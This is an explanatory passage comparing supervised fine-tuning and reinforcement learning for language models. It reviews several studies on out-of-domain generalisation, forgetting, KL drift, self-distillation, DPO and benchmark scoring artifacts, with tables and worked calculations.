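The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal amounts of computation. In the RL runs, a program checked each answer and assigned a reward.

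One task was the card game described earlier, in which the values of the jack, queen and king changed between training and the out-of-domain test. The other was to follow directions through city streets. The model answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training, but had to use relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule, so a model that followed its instructions could adapt.

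The table gives out-of-domain scores, which are the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of correct navigation steps.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

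SFT lowered all four scores and RL raised them. But forgetting how to navigate can't alone explain the SFT model's 1.3% score on navigation, because random choices among a few directions would be right more often. The model probably kept answering with compass directions.

Practice at correcting mistakes may explain some of RL's advantage. During RL, the model could see the checking program's feedback and revise its answer. In the text version of the card game, RL raised the out-of-domain score by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 points with one round, for the same amount of computation.

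RL also depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, the model wrote long, disorganised responses that earned no useful reward, and every RL run failed. But RL could not restore out-of-domain performance after too much SFT.

### Forgotten skill or ignored instruction?

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced SFT's failure and looked for its cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

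In their most revealing test, they stated a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. Llama solved 68% of the card games, almost as many as in the in-domain test (71%). When they scored by the new rule, Llama solved none. The model could still solve games under the old rule but ignored the new instruction. Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so the model could reach a low loss without learning to use the rule in the prompt.

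The researchers then changed the training data in two ways. They varied the rule from one prompt to the next, and they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table shows the percentage of card games that Llama solved.

| Training | Trained rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
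| SFT, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT, both changes | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Training on varied rules helped when the new rule needed only familiar arithmetic. When the numbers were unfamiliar, the model also needed training on worked reasoning. With both, SFT beat RL on every test except the one with five cards. Sokoban gave clearer evidence that worked reasoning alone may not be enough. When arbitrary symbols replaced the commands, Qwen solved 22% of puzzles after SFT on worked reasoning alone and 100% when the training prompts had also varied the commands.

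These results show that SFT's loss function does not make memorisation inevitable. They do not show that SFT can avoid memorisation without RL, because the worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same task, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct answers. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the reported tests, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. In Sokoban, RL brought Llama to only 43% in-domain, so outperforming RL there is weak evidence for SFT.

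The same mistake can occur in question answering. A model trained on only one answer format may keep using it when the prompt asks for another, as the models described earlier did when they answered trivia questions with "True". Varied prompts should reduce such errors, but they would not help when the model does not know the answer.

### How far does each method move the model?

A broader form of the claim concerns transfer between subjects. In 2025, Huan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, using either RL or SFT, and tested them on other tasks. According to Lin and colleagues, the RL models improved on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks, while the SFT models often got worse on non-reasoning tasks. The SFT models had also moved further from their starting models, as measured by KL divergence.

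The SFT answers in that study came from another Qwen model, so the comparison changed both the source of the answers and the training method. Training length also matters. Ren and colleagues later found, in the same setting, that much of the poor transfer seen after one pass over the training data disappeared after eight.

*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, offers an explanation for the difference in forgetting. RL trains on answers the model already produces with some probability, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. SFT on someone else's answers can require a much larger change to the model. According to Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, another 2025 study, *Retaining by Doing*, also credits on-policy data with reducing forgetting.

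A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. Of all the models that always answer it correctly, the closest to the original keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the original is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

If $p$ is 0.6, the divergence is 0.51. If SFT instead teaches the model to reproduce one particular 20-token answer, and the original model gave each token a probability of 0.4, the divergence is $-20\ln 0.4$, or about 18.3. Both models answer the question correctly, but the SFT model has moved much further from the original.

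Training on the model's own answers does not guarantee the smaller figure, because a model that memorised one of its own answers word for word could also change a lot. The calculation also covers only the training question, so it does not measure how much answers to other questions would change.

The loss function itself is less important than the comparison between SFT and RL suggests. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient of the expected reward for a single question is

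$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\text{correct})}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The average on the right is the SFT update for the model's own correct answers. So for a single question, RL and SFT on those answers start in exactly the same direction. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. The two methods can diverge after the first update, because RL samples new answers while ordinary SFT keeps training on the old ones.

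RL also chooses its own training questions, in effect. GRPO, the RL method in most of these experiments, scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a normalised reward of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. Ordinary SFT would still train the model on the given answer. RL therefore mostly skips facts that the model does not know, and training on such facts can make SFT harmful.

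Hou and colleagues found evidence that this selection matters. When they restricted SFT to problems the model had solved at least once during RL, average performance outside mathematics improved, even though the training set shrank to about 10,000 examples.

A small change to the model can mean that it learned little, rather than that training succeeded. In Karouzos and colleagues' forum experiment, GRPO changed Llama's win rates on engineering and cooking questions by less than 1 point each.

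### What happens when SFT gets as many answers as RL?

In studies that compare RL with SFT, RL usually trains on far more answers. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems from the public DAPO collection. GRPO generated eight answers to each problem, whereas their initial SFT datasets had at most one correct answer per problem. The SFT answers came either from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B.

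SFT with one answer per problem matched RL on mathematics. The average on five mathematics tests rose from 42.7 to 50.9 with RL, 51.3 with SFT on the RL-trained model's answers, and 50.3 with SFT on the larger model's answers. On twelve tests outside mathematics, RL was clearly ahead.

The researchers then enlarged the SFT datasets. With 39,623 examples, the number of correct answers in RL, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers came close to RL. Matching the total number of answers in RL took about 138,000 examples, of which 98,641 had wrong final answers.

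| Training | Number of answers | Source of the answers | Average of twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8 |
| RL | Eight per problem | The model, during training | 43.8 |
| SFT | 15,607 | Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT | 14,512 | RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT | About 138,000 | Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT | About 138,000 | RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT | About 138,000 | 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |

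More data closed the gap between SFT and RL only when most of it came from the RL-trained model. SFT on the larger model's answers was still 7 points behind RL when the number of answers matched. This supports the idea that training answers should be close to what the model would write itself. The successful SFT runs therefore depended on an earlier RL run to produce their data.

The mixed dataset's 0.6-point lead over RL is too small to show that SFT transfers better. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers trained each version only once. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. That mixture was half and half, so the best proportion also differed between the two models.

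Training on wrong answers did no harm, perhaps because much of their reasoning was correct. Hou and colleagues had two language models inspect 10,000 wrong answers from each dataset, and the models rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones left the average almost unchanged (43.4 against 43.7). Wrong solutions to mathematics problems can still contain useful steps, but a wrong answer to a closed-book question may contain only a false fact.

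Training on different answers helped more than repeating the same ones. When the researchers repeated a smaller dataset to match the computation, the average was lower. Ren and colleagues found the reverse for long reasoning. Their model had to learn an unfamiliar way of reasoning, which may take repetition. Hou's model was trained mostly on answers from a version of itself, so it may have had less to learn from further passes.

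### Do rare solution methods explain the benefit of more data?

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare methods for solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each answer, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, which gave 138 methods in total. The dataset with one answer per problem covered 101 of them, and the one with eight covered 132. But they counted a method as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large would cover more methods even if each method made up the same share of answers.

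In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers generated extra answers and kept only those that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on these answers used rare methods in 455 responses, 40 of them correct, compared with 550 responses, 108 of them correct, for the model trained on the full range. Rare methods in training therefore affected how the model answered questions in other subjects, although these counts do not measure the effect on its overall accuracy.

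They also proved a related result for a highly simplified one-layer model with $K$ correct solutions per question. With RL, the model learns all the solutions about equally, while with SFT it learns each in proportion to its frequency. On new questions that require one particular solution, the SFT-trained model succeeds if that solution makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, but is right at most half the time if the share is $1/K$ or less. For $K = 100$, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. The proof assumes that the model already links each clue in a question to its answer, so it does not apply to facts the model has never learned.

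### Why are some MMLU-Pro scores below chance?

Some of the apparent difference between SFT and RL probably comes from unreadable answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, while guessing would score about 10%. A model that only lacked knowledge could not do so badly, unless it somehow avoided the correct options.

The starting model's score also supports this. Hou and colleagues measured 9.2%, but Qwen, the model's developer, lists 45 for it. In its own MMLU-Pro tests of pretrained models, Qwen used five solved examples, which show a model how to present its answer. Hou's team instead used a chat layout, which a pretrained model may not handle well.

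A mismatch between training and scoring could explain the lowest scores. The mathematics prompts asked for the final answer in a box. Scoring code for MMLU-Pro often searches for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, so it would miss a correct letter in a box. Long answers that ended before reaching a conclusion would also lower the scores. The paper does not report how many answers its scoring program could read, so the exact cause is uncertain.

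Leaving out MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, a modified version with the same flaw, gives an estimate of how much this matters. The table covers the SFT runs with one answer per problem.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Average of all twelve tests | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 21.0 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 45.7 | 31.8 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 19.4 | 13.8 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
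| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 15.1 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 1.1 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

Without the two tests, RL's lead over SFT on the RL-trained model's answers shrinks from about 5 points to 1.6, and its lead over SFT on the mixed dataset almost disappears. SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers is still 3 points behind RL, so readability does not explain the whole difference.

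The same problem affects the experiment with 138,000 answers, for which the paper reports only averages. If the extra data had raised the two MMLU-Pro scores to RL's level and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by 3.7 points, compared with the actual rise of 5.0. Much of the gain could therefore have come from the model producing more answers that the scoring program could read.

RL's advantage on these tests is useful, because a model should answer in the requested form, but it is not an advantage in knowledge or reasoning. On more ordinary question-answering tests, RL brought no gain and mainly avoided the loss that came with SFT. The model scored 33.6% on HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exam questions, both before and after RL. On a set of hard school science questions, its score went from 42.1% to 42.0%. SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers lowered these scores by 2.2 and 4.3 points.

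### An on-policy method that transfers badly

If on-policy training were enough for good transfer, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) should transfer well. SDPO is unrelated to DPO, despite the similar name. It trains a model on its own attempts as follows.

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. A copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the question together with one of the correct answers.
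3. At each position in one of the model's attempts, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the model itself does not see the correct answer.

The loss for an attempt $y$ is

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the question and $z$ is the correct answer shown to the teacher. In practice, SDPO compares only the model's most likely tokens.

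Adhinarta and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO, which also trains on the model's own answers but uses only a reward for the final result. They trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from one of four sciences, or on using software tools, then tested it on all five domains. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over four runs. The columns for other sciences exclude tool use.

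| Trained on | SDPO, in-domain | SDPO, all other domains | SDPO, other sciences | GRPO, in-domain | GRPO, all other domains | GRPO, other sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +22.0 | −12.8 | −17.5 | +20.5 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Chemistry | +36.4 | −16.6 | −13.0 | +27.6 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Materials science | +14.5 | −7.1 | −1.9 | +17.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Physics | +13.9 | −12.5 | −1.6 | +13.2 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
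| Tool use | −4.4 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +8.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

SDPO and GRPO reached similar in-domain scores in three of the four sciences, and SDPO did better in chemistry. Yet SDPO lowered the average for the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1 point. When trained on tool use, SDPO slightly improved the science scores but did not improve tool use itself.

For question answering, the loss of accuracy outside the training subject depended on what that subject was. SDPO training on biology or chemistry greatly reduced accuracy on other sciences. After training on physics, most of the average loss came from tool use, where accuracy fell from 57.9% to 12.5% and varied widely between runs. SDPO training on materials science or physics raised scores in biology and chemistry by 2 to 6 points, although training on materials science lowered the physics score and vice versa.

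Unreadable answers are a less likely explanation here than for MMLU-Pro. All the science questions were multiple-choice, and the biology-trained model answered biology questions much better than before, so it is unlikely to have lost the ability to give a readable answer only on physics questions.

The teacher may cause the problem. It is given a correct answer, so it can express confidence where the model has grounds for uncertainty. Adhinarta and colleagues cite evidence that such teachers rarely use words such as "wait" and "perhaps", and that models trained to match them become worse at correcting their own mistakes. The model learns to write as if it had information that it will not have at test time. SFT on unknown facts may have a similar effect.

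The failure also appeared within a single domain. GRPO raised the scores of three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points on programming problems not used in training, while SDPO lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9. SDPO raised scores by 18 to 23 points on the problems used in training. Models trained with SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions to each training problem, which suggests that they had memorised some of them.

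### Distance or direction?

The SDPO results show that training on a model's own text is not enough for good transfer. They do not rule out that smaller changes to the model cause less forgetting. SDPO's teacher could have moved the model further from its starting point than GRPO did, and the main comparison does not report how far either method moved it.

Adhinarta and colleagues measured the direction of each method's first update. They used cosine similarity to compare the method's gradient on training problems with the GRPO gradient on new problems. The value ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). If it is positive, a small enough step along the method's gradient should improve performance on the new problems.

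For programming with Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO, which fits their different results on new problems. For Qwen3-14B, the values were +0.07 and +0.01, but the errors are large enough that this difference is uncertain.

The first update can also be a poor predictor of the final result. On mathematics, SFT had a similarity of −0.08 with Qwen3-8B, so a small step should have made the model slightly worse. But with the model's long-reasoning mode switched off, SFT raised its average on three competitions from 19.3% to 50.0%. GRPO trained in the same mode reached 23.7%. With long reasoning switched on, the two methods scored about the same (63.0% and 64.3%). SFT had probably taught the model to reason at length even when that mode was off, which is a large change in behaviour that a measure of small steps would not detect.

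### Can developers limit drift during SFT?

If excessive change causes poor transfer, a penalty for moving away from the starting model should help. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{start}}\|^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps the weights closer to their original values. The table shows Llama's success rates as percentages. The column for new Sokoban commands averages three sets of commands.

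| Training | Sokoban, trained commands | Sokoban, new commands | Card game, trained rule | Card game, face cards count as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 92 | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| Penalty with α = 0.05 | 93 | 3 | 34 | 18 |
| Penalty with α = 0.5 | 77 | 59 | 15 | 7 |
| SFT with varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 82 | 64 |

The strong penalty let Llama follow new Sokoban commands but almost prevented it from learning the card game. Varied prompts worked better in both tasks. A penalty limits necessary changes to the model as well as harmful ones. With varied prompts, the model can no longer do well by ignoring the rule, so training no longer favours the harmful change.

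The best penalty strength also differed between tasks. In the card game, a much weaker penalty of 0.01 gave a better compromise, at 56% on the trained rule and 17% when face cards counted as 5. This was still well below the result with varied prompts.

Penalties look more useful for protecting existing facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' closed-book experiments, a KL penalty preserved most old facts and hardly limited the learning of new ones. A model can learn where an invented city lies without changing its answer about Milan, but learning a card game may require a much broader change in how it responds.

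Proximal SFT (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) limits individual updates instead. It borrows clipping from PPO, the RL method that Chu and colleagues used. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by a set proportion since the answers were generated (in PPO) or the last reference copy of the model was made (in proximal SFT). Lin and colleagues describe its purpose as discouraging overconfident updates and keeping the model's outputs varied. Like a penalty, it leaves the training answers unchanged, so it would not by itself fix a dataset full of identical prompts or unfamiliar facts.

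### Where does off-policy DPO fit?

DPO learns from both right and wrong answers, as RL does, but it usually trains on a fixed set of answers, as SFT does. RL with a KL penalty measures drift on answers the current model generates, whereas DPO measures it only on the recorded pairs, so off-policy DPO can miss changes in the answers the model would give.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments on factual questions come closest to separating the effect of the method from that of the data. SFT on GPT-4's answers greatly lowered Qwen's scores on other tests. Switching either to DPO or to Qwen's own answers avoided nearly all of that loss, but only making both changes raised the scores. Much of the loss came from answers in the wrong form, so the results are better evidence about preserving the ability to answer than about preserving facts.

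DPO's protection also depends on how developers build the preference pairs. It failed when the preferred answers came from GPT-4 and the rejected ones from Baichuan. The two sets of answers differed in style, and the model could learn to recognise that difference without becoming more accurate.
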